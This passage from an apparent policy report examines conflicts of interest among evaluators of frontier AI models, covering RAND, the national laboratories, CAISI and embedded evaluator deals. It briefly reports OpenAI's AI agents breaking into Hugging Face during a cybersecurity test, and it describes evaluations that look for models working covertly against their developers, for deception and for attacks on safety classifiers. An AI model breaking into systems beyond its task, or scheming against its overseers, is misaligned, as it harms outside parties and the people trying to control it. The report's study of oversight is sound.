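The trustees were "financially disinterested", so Matheny would not have made money if the order helped Anthropic. That removes the most obvious motive for bias, but not every one. A trustee must ensure that Anthropic balances its stockholders' interests with the public's, and could sincerely come to believe that the public would be better off if Anthropic did well. A rival developer would have reason to worry about that belief. If OpenAI had been asked to give RAND an unreleased model in the autumn of 2023, it would have been dealing with an organization whose head helped choose Anthropic's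 directors.

The usual safeguards would probably have missed this tie. The financial disclosure forms that the Pentagon required in its data-access pilot cover what a researcher owns, and Matheny owned nothing relevant. The Defense Department's rule on shared board members applies to a contractor's directors, but a trustee only elects directors.

Resigning was the right remedy and required little of RAND, but it did not undo the harm to RAND's reputation, since Cruz was still citing the trusteeship the following September. Such conflicts are also hard to avoid in a small field. Paul Christiano, another of the first five trustees, left the Trust before joining the government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team became METR.

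### Did RAND break an FFRDC rule?

There is no good evidence that RAND broke the FFRDC rules. Cruz accused it of having too much influence and objectionable associations, which the rules do not forbid. The ban on competing is not relevant, because RAND was not bidding against anyone when it advised the White House. The duty to be objective is more relevant, but it applies to RAND's four FFRDCs, not to RAND as a whole. A critic would have to show that one of those centers did the drafting under the influence of outside money, or that the gifts distorted its work for its sponsor. Neither Cruz nor the Politico report he relied on supplied evidence of either.

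If one of the centers had used Open Philanthropy's money for the work, it would have needed its sponsor's permission, because Open Philanthropy would have been a nonsponsor. The gifts went to Matheny and to programs outside the centers, so this requirement did not apply.

### Did the rules reach RAND's other work?

The FFRDC rules mostly did not cover RAND's outside funding. The regulation exempts a parent organization's other business from the ban on competing, and the regulation's remaining duties apply to the center. RAND distinguishes its FFRDCs from its other research divisions and from projects it funds with donations.

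The parent organization's funding could still impair a center's objectivity. If a large shareholder in a developer gave money to another part of RAND, Project Air Force might have a conflict of interest in assessing that developer's model, and the center's sponsor might never learn of the gift.

The rules might protect an FFRDC's verdict from its parent's donors, if the sponsor asked the right questions. They don't protect against bias in work the parent does under its own name, even though much of the public would see only the word "RAND" on the cover.

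### Does an appearance of bias matter?

An appearance of bias does more damage to an evaluator than to a think tank. A skeptical reader of a policy paper can check the reasoning and look up the sources, so if RAND broke no rule and its research is sound, it is fair to ask readers to judge the research. But a reader cannot repeat a test of an unreleased model and must decide whether to believe the tester.

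Readers could also suspect RAND of opposite biases. Open Philanthropy funded RAND because it was worried about advanced AI, so some readers would expect RAND to exaggerate a model's dangers. Others would notice Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and expect RAND to be lenient with Anthropic and hard on its competitors. A harsh report on an OpenAI model would seem to confirm both suspicions, even if the testers had been careful.

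Refusing all private money would not solve the problem. In his letter, Cruz also attacked RAND's misinformation research for the Department of Homeland Security, which sponsors one of RAND's FFRDCs. A critic who distrusts the administration sees federal funding as evidence of bias too. And a rule against every tie to the industry or its donors would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

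A more practical question is whether anyone connected to the tester stands to gain from a particular verdict. A disclosed gift from a foundation that worries about AI but owns no shares in a developer seems tolerable. Disclosure does not seem enough when the donor is a major shareholder in the company being tested, or when someone connected to the tester sits on a body that chooses the company's directors.

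### RAND in 2026

RAND's work has moved closer to the kind that raises these problems. RAND's *Canary* describes a joint project with METR to evaluate frontier models before release, covering misuse and autonomous behavior, alongside biosecurity research. Matheny called it RAND's first project to assess frontier systems while they are still in development. RAND now depends on AI companies for access to their models, as well as on donors for money.

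The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED, raised about $38 million for Canary. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), and the remaining roughly $21 million was presumably for RAND. RAND's discretionary funds and unnamed "partner collaborations" pay for related research.

Canary belongs to the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, and RAND states that donors support much of that center's research. The center is not one of the four FFRDCs, so a developer that gave Canary access to a model could not rely on the FFRDC rules. The center also draws on researchers from throughout RAND, some of whom may divide their time between Canary and an FFRDC. An FFRDC owes its government sponsor full disclosure of its affairs, so the developer would want to know who these researchers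 were and to have written assurance that what they learned at Canary would stay there.

RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show contributions of $96.7 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from $32.7 million the year before, an increase from about 6% to 17% of total revenue. Not all of this money was for AI. RAND counts an unconditional pledge in full when it receives it, so a few multiyear pledges could explain much of the increase. According to the same accounts, federal agencies supplied 92% of RAND's US contract and grant revenue. That figure leaves out contributions, so anyone relying on it would badly underestimate how much RAND depends on donors.

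RAND is fairly open about who the donors are. It published its latest tax return in July (RAND, 2026). On RAND's website, the division that contains the AI center names 19 supporters, including Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025). No frontier developer is on the list, but the list omits how much the donors gave and what they own. One of them, the investor Jaan Tallinn, led the same 2021 funding round for Anthropic that Moskovitz joined. The list also covers only philanthropy, while RAND as a whole counts the private sector among its research sponsors.

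RAND's *Research Integrity* commits the organization to avoiding "both the appearance and reality" of conflicts of interest through staff training, project screening and mandatory disclosure. This is a higher standard than that of the FFRDC rules, which do not mention appearances. But it is only a general promise, and an outsider cannot easily tell how RAND applies it to a given project.

RAND has a much more detailed procedure for research that the US Public Health Service pays for. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* requires investigators to take training, keep proof of it for auditors, and disclose foreign and domestic financial interests relevant to their work. RAND has these rules because a federal regulation requires them of anyone who takes the health service's money. The rules would not cover a project like Canary, which runs on philanthropic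 funds. A federal agency that hired RAND to test AI models could impose similar rules in the contract, and it should extend them to unpaid positions such as Matheny's seat on the Trust.

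## National laboratories working with AI developers

RAND keeps its evaluation project, Canary, outside its FFRDCs, but 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are themselves FFRDCs, sponsored by the department. The department runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, with its own staff. Some of the 16 have already worked with frontier models, and one has held a copy of a developer's model weights.

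Working with companies is part of these laboratories' job. Gallo counts 26 of the 41 FFRDCs as research and development laboratories, a class whose tasks include transferring new technology to the private sector. RAND's centers belong to a different class, which exists to give agencies independent analysis and advice. A partnership with OpenAI therefore fits the mission of Los Alamos much better than it would fit the mission of RAND's Project Air Force. Such a partnership becomes a problem when the government asks the laboratory to evaluate the company's AI.

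### Anthropic and the nuclear weapons agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, oversees three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. In April 2024 it began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would give people dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the tests started with Claude 3 Sonnet, and a pilot program that ran through February 2025 extended them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

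A company can't easily run this test alone, because the government classifies much of the information needed to grade it. Anthropic's staff could ask Claude how to design part of a nuclear bomb, but they might not know whether the answer was right. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a summary of a Wired report, includes the objection that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea got the bomb without a chatbot's help. That is a fair reason to expect little danger from a model, but someone with access to the classified information still has to check.

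The tests ran in a top secret cloud operated by Amazon Web Services, on servers that the Energy Department already used. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and already hosted Claude for other customers. A cloud of this kind has no connection to the public internet, so Anthropic almost certainly had to place a copy of the weights there. Neither Anthropic nor Axios mentions NNSA's testers receiving the weights themselves. The weights probably left Anthropic's ordinary systems without going to the government or a laboratory.

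Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that after NNSA staff had tested the models for a year, NNSA, the national laboratories and Anthropic built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmful and harmless ones. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, which turned it into the classifier. Anthropic then used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

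The artificial prompts were sensible because NNSA could not reveal everything it knew about weapons and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. This implies that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300 prompts, which would leave only about 80 harmless ones. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4% at the 95% confidence level.

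Even a much lower rate would matter, because very few real conversations are about building a bomb. If one in every 1,000 conversations were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about ten false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught.

Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarizes flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. These results are better evidence than those from the artificial prompts, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real use.

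Anthropic published the classifier's method and test figures, and it promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It didn't publish what NNSA had learned about Claude's own ability to help build a weapon. There may be good reasons to keep that secret, but it means the public wasn't told how dangerous the model would be without the classifier. Anthropic calls the arrangement a partnership and does not name the type of contract. It also credits NNSA's staff with the testing, so the laboratories' role is unclear beyond their work on the classifier.

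### OpenAI at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced in July that its scientists would study whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with the laboratory work behind a biological threat. In earlier experiments, which used only written tasks, ChatGPT-4 had provided a "mild uplift" in people's ability to find relevant information. In the new study, experts would carry out and troubleshoot a safe procedure, using standard laboratory tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The researchers would measure how much the model improved the experts' accuracy and the number of tasks they completed.

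OpenAI did not have to share much for the study. GPT-4o was already available to the public, and the announcement doesn't mention its weights. But the study would follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tracks and evaluates severe risks. Scientists can measure risks honestly under a developer's framework, although the developer will have had the first say in what counts as dangerous.

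OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) described the biological work as successful. Neither announcement includes the scientists' findings, so anyone relying on the two would know only the plan and OpenAI's favorable opinion of it.

OpenAI also announced that it had agreed to work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI representatives delivered the model in May 2025, arriving with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases contained the weights of o3, a model the company had released to the public the month before.

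In this case the weights plainly left OpenAI's servers, since Los Alamos keeps its computers isolated from the wider internet. By August, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), o3 was running on Venado on a classified network, where researchers from all three weapons laboratories could use it. OpenAI can monitor an ordinary customer's use of a model and cut it off, but it presumably can't do either remotely on a classified network. It kept some influence through employees with security clearances, who review proposed uses and advise on safety.

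A leading developer was therefore willing to let an FFRDC hold its model weights, but the circumstances were favorable. Los Alamos already had guards and classified networks to protect nuclear secrets. Although two hard drives went missing there in 2000, few evaluators could offer comparable security. OpenAI also gained a prestigious user, and a leak could not have disrupted o3's launch because the model was already on the market. An evaluator testing models before release would be asking for more sensitive weights. It would also struggle to wait the three or four months that passed between the agreement and the delivery, although later deliveries might be faster.

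Los Alamos installed o3 for its own work, mainly national security research such as studying how plutonium ages. With the weights on its own machine, the laboratory was in a good position to examine the model's internals, but neither it nor OpenAI announced a plan to do so. They also did not disclose the type of contract, who could copy the files, or who would have to delete them once o3 was out of date. Another developer could not ask for the same terms because it would not know what they were.

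### The Genesis Mission

President Trump established the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Under it, the Energy Department is using AI to speed up research and is building a national platform that combines government data, supercomputers and AI models. Hansen reported in *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission* that at least 24 technology companies had agreed to help, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. The developer Reflection AI signed a memorandum of understanding in May 2026 to supply its open-source platform to all 17 national laboratories. Such a memorandum usually records the parties' intentions and creates few enforceable duties, so a developer that wanted firm protection for a secret would need a further contract.

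In July, 20 more agencies joined the Genesis Mission with a combined commitment of over $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The same month, Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* that Los Alamos and Sandia would lead 13 projects. NIST joined in August but assigned the work to its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, not to CAISI, which it also houses (NIST, 2026).

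On October 8, the White House announced that 11 partners had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the program's consortium. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google also contributed. Businesses paid for only $256.7 million of research at all FFRDCs in fiscal year 2025. The companies presumably value their credits at their own prices and may spread them over several years, so the pledges are worth less than the same amount in cash. They are still very large by the laboratories' usual standards.

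Computing credits normally pay for work on the provider's own machines, which suggests that most developers will keep their weights under this arrangement. Some of the models that the laboratories run themselves have weights that anyone can download, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing a laboratory's copy. Jamison (2026) reported in *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* that Argonne National Laboratory offers researchers three such models: Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

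Arcee AI, a company that develops open models, is leading a Genesis project to build Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific computing (Arcee AI, 2026). Scientists at the national laboratories will supply training material, design the evaluations and validate the results, so they will both help to build the model and judge it. This seems reasonable for a research tool, since the people who will use it know best whether it works. It would be a poor way to decide whether the model was dangerous, because the scientists would have spent months trying to make it succeed.

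### CRADAs and privately funded work

A company that wants to work with a national laboratory usually signs one of two kinds of contract. The first is a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Congress created these agreements in 1986 and extended them to contractor-operated laboratories in 1989. Under a CRADA, the laboratory and the company do research together, and both can contribute staff, equipment and the use of their facilities. The company can also contribute money, but the laboratory cannot pay the company.

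The CRADA law bars a laboratory from disclosing trade secrets it obtains from a partner company, with no time limit. A developer's model weights and training methods should qualify as trade secrets if it shares them under a CRADA. The government may also withhold results of the joint work from the public for up to five years if they would have counted as trade secrets had they come from the company.

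A CRADA can keep test results confidential for five years, a period better suited to a new alloy, which a manufacturer might sell for decades, than to an AI model. If a laboratory found that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon, the agreement could keep the finding confidential until well after the developer had replaced the model. Confidentiality would benefit the developer and stop attackers from learning about the weakness, but it would also keep the public from learning whether to trust the model while it was in use. A CRADA for safety testing would need a separate promise to publish at least the conclusion.

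Under a CRADA, the company can choose an exclusive license, within an agreed field, to an invention that the laboratory's employees make in the joint work, while the government keeps the right to use it. If a laboratory tester discovered a better way to block dangerous requests, the developer could secure the commercial rights. Exclusive rights could keep a useful safeguard from other developers, which is hard to justify when taxpayers have paid for part of the research. The Air Force's 1961 policy for Aerospace and similar companies aimed instead at government ownership of inventions.

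Under the second kind of contract, which the Energy Department calls a Strategic Partnership Project, an outside client pays the full cost of the work. Its legal basis includes a section of the Atomic Energy Act that allows the department to do research for others where private laboratories are inadequate. The overhauled acquisition rules no longer list companies among an FFRDC's possible outside clients, which raises doubt about whether a center can accept a developer's money. The department's separate authority largely removes that doubt for its own laboratories, but a center sponsored by another agency might not have such authority.

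The department must approve each project under an order that requires the work to fit the missions of the department and the laboratory, not interfere with their other programs or burden them later, and not put the laboratory in direct competition with the domestic private sector. Testing a model for nuclear weapons risks should easily meet the competition requirement, because no private evaluator has the classified knowledge. A general test of whether the model refuses harmful requests might not meet it, since commercial firms already offer that service.

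A company that pays the full cost of a laboratory's work can often keep the results as its own property. That is fair when a manufacturer wants a part tested. But in an AI safety test, the developer would pay the tester and could then decide whether anyone else saw the findings, and the public has reason to dislike both. A CRADA would generally be better, provided the government covered the laboratory's share of the cost.

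### The partner as examiner

If the government asked Los Alamos whether OpenAI's next model could help someone make a biological weapon, the laboratory would be judging a company whose technology it uses. It runs one of OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer, and the national laboratories together use the company's models for hundreds of applications. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent" on the Venado model. The laboratory's managers may well want its successor, and OpenAI can decide whether to supply it, so a harsh verdict could leave their colleagues without a tool they rely on.

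Under the 2025 proposal's definition of impaired objectivity, Los Alamos would appear to have a conflict of interest in this case, even if its biologists never used Venado and reported exactly what they found. The definition covers anything that might influence the contractor, so nobody has to show that it did. There is no evidence that OpenAI's partnership affected the 2024 study, or that NNSA was lenient in testing Claude. But the parties have published so little of what the testers found that an outsider could not tell whether either happened.

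Genesis strengthens the laboratories' interest in good relations with developers. According to Wilkinson, large teams had to include a company partner to compete in one $293 million round of research funding. A laboratory that wanted to join a large team therefore needed a company willing to work with it. Companies were the most common kind of participant in the first 278 team awards.

Sponsors are normally expected to notice such a conflict and step in, but here the sponsor has the same interest as its contractor. The Energy Department recruited the developers, and its officials will want to report that the partnerships are succeeding. The conflict rules protect an agency from a contractor whose interests differ from its own, so they are a weak defense when both would prefer good news about the same company. An official could truthfully certify that the laboratory had hidden nothing from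 the department, and the conflict would remain.

The laboratories' operators may have other conflicts of interest. Honeywell runs Sandia through a subsidiary, and the group that took over Lawrence Livermore in 2007 included the University of California, the engineering company Bechtel and the nuclear manufacturer BWX Technologies. None of these firms develops frontier models, so they have little reason to steal one. But any of them could buy AI services from a developer or supply equipment for its data centers, and would then benefit from keeping it as a business partner. The nonprofits and universities that run Los Alamos have no shareholders, but universities accept gifts and research money from AI companies.

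Developers, by contrast, worry that the laboratories also build models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes how Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained a prototype together without pooling their classified data. Each laboratory trained on its own data, then they exchanged and averaged the resulting weights and began another round. They built the prototype partly because commercial models often gave poor answers to questions about their work.

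The Air Force's advisers in 1960 counted experimental systems as competition, so they would probably have objected to a tester that builds its own model. The objection seems weaker today, because a model for weapons scientists takes few customers from OpenAI. But the same three laboratories share o3 on Venado, and studying it could help their researchers improve their own model. A developer could reasonably ask for a contract term that prohibits using the findings this way, like the Pentagon pilot's ban on using contractors' data for other research.

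A good reply to much of this criticism is that testers learn their trade by working closely with developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close an attack had come and refine the next one. At critical times the two sides communicated daily. Anthropic thinks that long collaboration uncovers more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation does. The company benefits from presenting its testers as both friendly and capable, but the argument is plausible. The nuclear classifier also depended on repeated exchanges between weapons experts and model experts.

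Using a model can give a laboratory a reason to test it strictly. Scientists who rely on o3 for nuclear weapons research need to know when it makes mistakes. This incentive is strongest for faults that would hurt the laboratory itself. It is much weaker for the risk that a member of the public will use the model to make a pathogen, because a model could work very well for research at Los Alamos and still be unsafe to release.

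The reply justifies close contact during testing, but not everything else the laboratories receive. A tester can talk to a developer's engineers every day without depending on the developer for free computing credits or as a partner in its next grant application. The department could assign evaluations to staff whose budgets and promotions don't depend on Genesis, and publish a list of what each developer has given the laboratory. It could also let another agency commission the test, perhaps through CAISI's interagency testing group.

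For AI tests involving nuclear weapons, the government has little choice but to accept some conflict of interest, because almost nobody outside NNSA and its laboratories could run them. More organizations could run tests in biology and cybersecurity. In 2024 the Energy Department could probably have found a capable laboratory with no close ties to the developer being tested. Finding one is now considerably harder, because one developer supplies all 17 laboratories and several others support the same consortium.

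## How developers give evaluators access today

Five developers already let the US government test their models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI have recently agreed to let private evaluators work inside their offices. None of these testers is an FFRDC. Using an FFRDC would be worth the trouble only if it improved on the terms that developers and the public have now.

### CAISI's agreements

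Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government that CAISI convenes.

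An FFRDC would struggle to get much better access than this. Developers have repeatedly given government employees versions of their models that could do real harm if misused. They had some reason to trust them, because the Trade Secrets Act binds federal employees and CAISI sells nothing that a developer's secrets could improve. An FFRDC would add another organization with its own staff and computers, and its parent may have other business. If secrecy were the only concern, a developer might prefer to keep working with CAISI, although it should ask how many people in other agencies will see its model.

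In March 2026, CAISI also began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on evaluation methods that keep data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If these methods work, a tester might be able to question a model without showing the developer the questions or seeing the developer's secrets.

The public gets much less from these agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. NIST gives a figure of 40 evaluations without listing the models or what CAISI found. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact within the government, and the agreements are meant to encourage companies to improve their products voluntarily. CAISI therefore has some reason not to embarrass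 companies, since it needs them to stay willing to talk to it.

The terms can also change with the administration. CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. An FFRDC's sponsoring agreement can last five years, so it might be a little more stable, but a new administration would still control the sponsor.

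### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It assigned the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, to lead classified tests of what AI systems could do in a cyberattack. The results determine which systems count as "covered frontier models." The order asks developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

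The framework for this early access is voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the government had completed the framework by its August deadline and was discussing next steps.

The NSA is a sensible choice in some respects because it knows how real attackers break into well-defended networks and has long experience of keeping secrets. But because the tests are classified, the public cannot check how the agency decides which models are dangerous, and a developer may not learn exactly why its model was judged dangerous.

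The NSA may also want to use the models it tests. Three days after the order, the president told the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their own staff. Such an agency would want to keep a model's hacking abilities away from foreign governments but might be glad to have them itself, so it could test the model thoroughly and still be a poor judge of whether anyone should have it.

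The Congressional Research Service identifies two risks for companies that volunteer. Officials may ask more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the developer's own attempts to break it. The government would also create an attractive target for hackers by collecting sensitive details about several companies' models. One proposal would add FFRDCs to the order's process, which could bring in useful expertise but would also mean more places to protect.

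Developers have a further reason for caution. The same analysis mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. It does not link that decision to testing under the order, but a company deciding whether to hand over its next model a month early would surely consider the suspension.

The order provides no new money, so the agencies have to pay for the work from existing appropriations. It does not specify how they should divide the technical tasks.

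### Nonprofits with limited access

Private evaluators have tested unreleased models for several years, mostly on terms that each developer set. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs could test early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI pays its assessors in money or subsidized computing and says that payment never depends on whether the results are favorable.

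METR, which refuses payment for its risk assessments, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. At Brundage and colleagues' rough prices, that would pay for several of even the most demanding audits. A lack of federal money is not what prevents independent testing for now, but it could become a problem later because METR's backers may lose interest and few evaluators can raise as much.

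Small evaluators are more clearly at a disadvantage in security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a small group within METR may see. The system is mainly meant to prevent careless leaks, though it also limits what any one dishonest employee could give away. In August METR disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and later they had systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive either time. It deserves credit for disclosing the incidents, but a national laboratory with guards and classified networks would be much harder to steal information from.

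Evaluators have also been short of time. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, with six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' parent organization has sued OpenAI, but these details come from the investigators' own account.

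Readers may not be able to tell how much a developer has removed from a report. METR acknowledged that redactions to its *Frontier Risk Report* removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the published text does not mark every redaction. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it relied on unpublished evidence from Anthropic, such as a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence from the public version.

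### The pledges of September 2026

On September 12, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". On September 29, leaders of six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

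An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow a model through training, talk to the people building it and check whether the company keeps its promises. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels that are useful for comparing such arrangements. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At AAL-4, the highest, they check the developer continuously, using methods that should work even if someone is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features that are standard in older industries. Embedding evaluators should raise the level of assurance, but how far depends on what the developer lets them see and say.

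Embedding evaluators also does little to fix weaknesses in the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to make results meaningful outside the specific settings of a test. An FFRDC would have the same problem.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that reports would leak trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' internal design.

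Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. These terms are much better than the ones METR had in June, when OpenAI's lawyers had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's evaluators may also work for other developers, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains. The company generally tries to share architectural details, after an internal review, when a question depends on them. An FFRDC that tested several companies' models would probably face the same restriction, even though it is banned from competing.

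METR's embedded team also works separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. The acquisition regulation does not require a similar separation between an FFRDC and its parent, so in this respect a private contract already protects a developer better than the FFRDC rules do.

Anthropic does not offer every evaluator the terms it gave METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. A new FFRDC with no record of testing frontier models might well have to start on the same terms as SecureBio.

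Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, fits these criteria poorly. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

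Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so it may not be financially dependent in the strict sense. But a harsh report could damage the joint business, and that risk would be a clear case of impaired objectivity under the definitions federal agencies proposed in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which will make both reluctant to let the partnership fail.

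Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better than this way of paying. An FFRDC could offer such government funding, so one leading developer has endorsed at least the funding principle behind it.

### OpenAI's terms

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to work covertly against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

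OpenAI offers evaluators access to saved versions of models, source code, training data and its own researchers, "based on what each evaluation needs", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In practice this access can be fairly narrow. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning traces, and with selected internal tests. OpenAI must approve each staff member in advance. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

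Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. More seriously, Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will test at least one such model. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

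Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer engagement, in which a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi quotes the engagement's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

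The rule about conversations has some justification, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating gossip, but it also lets the company decide how much weight to give a candid remark. OpenAI keeps a list of employees with whom Apollo may talk freely. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who isn't on the list therefore could not quietly report a problem by approaching the assessors.

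In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and an outsider cannot tell who is right. Either way, colleagues who heard the story might hesitate to speak to an evaluator. FFRDC status would not help, because its rules protect the government's interests and do not protect a developer's employees.

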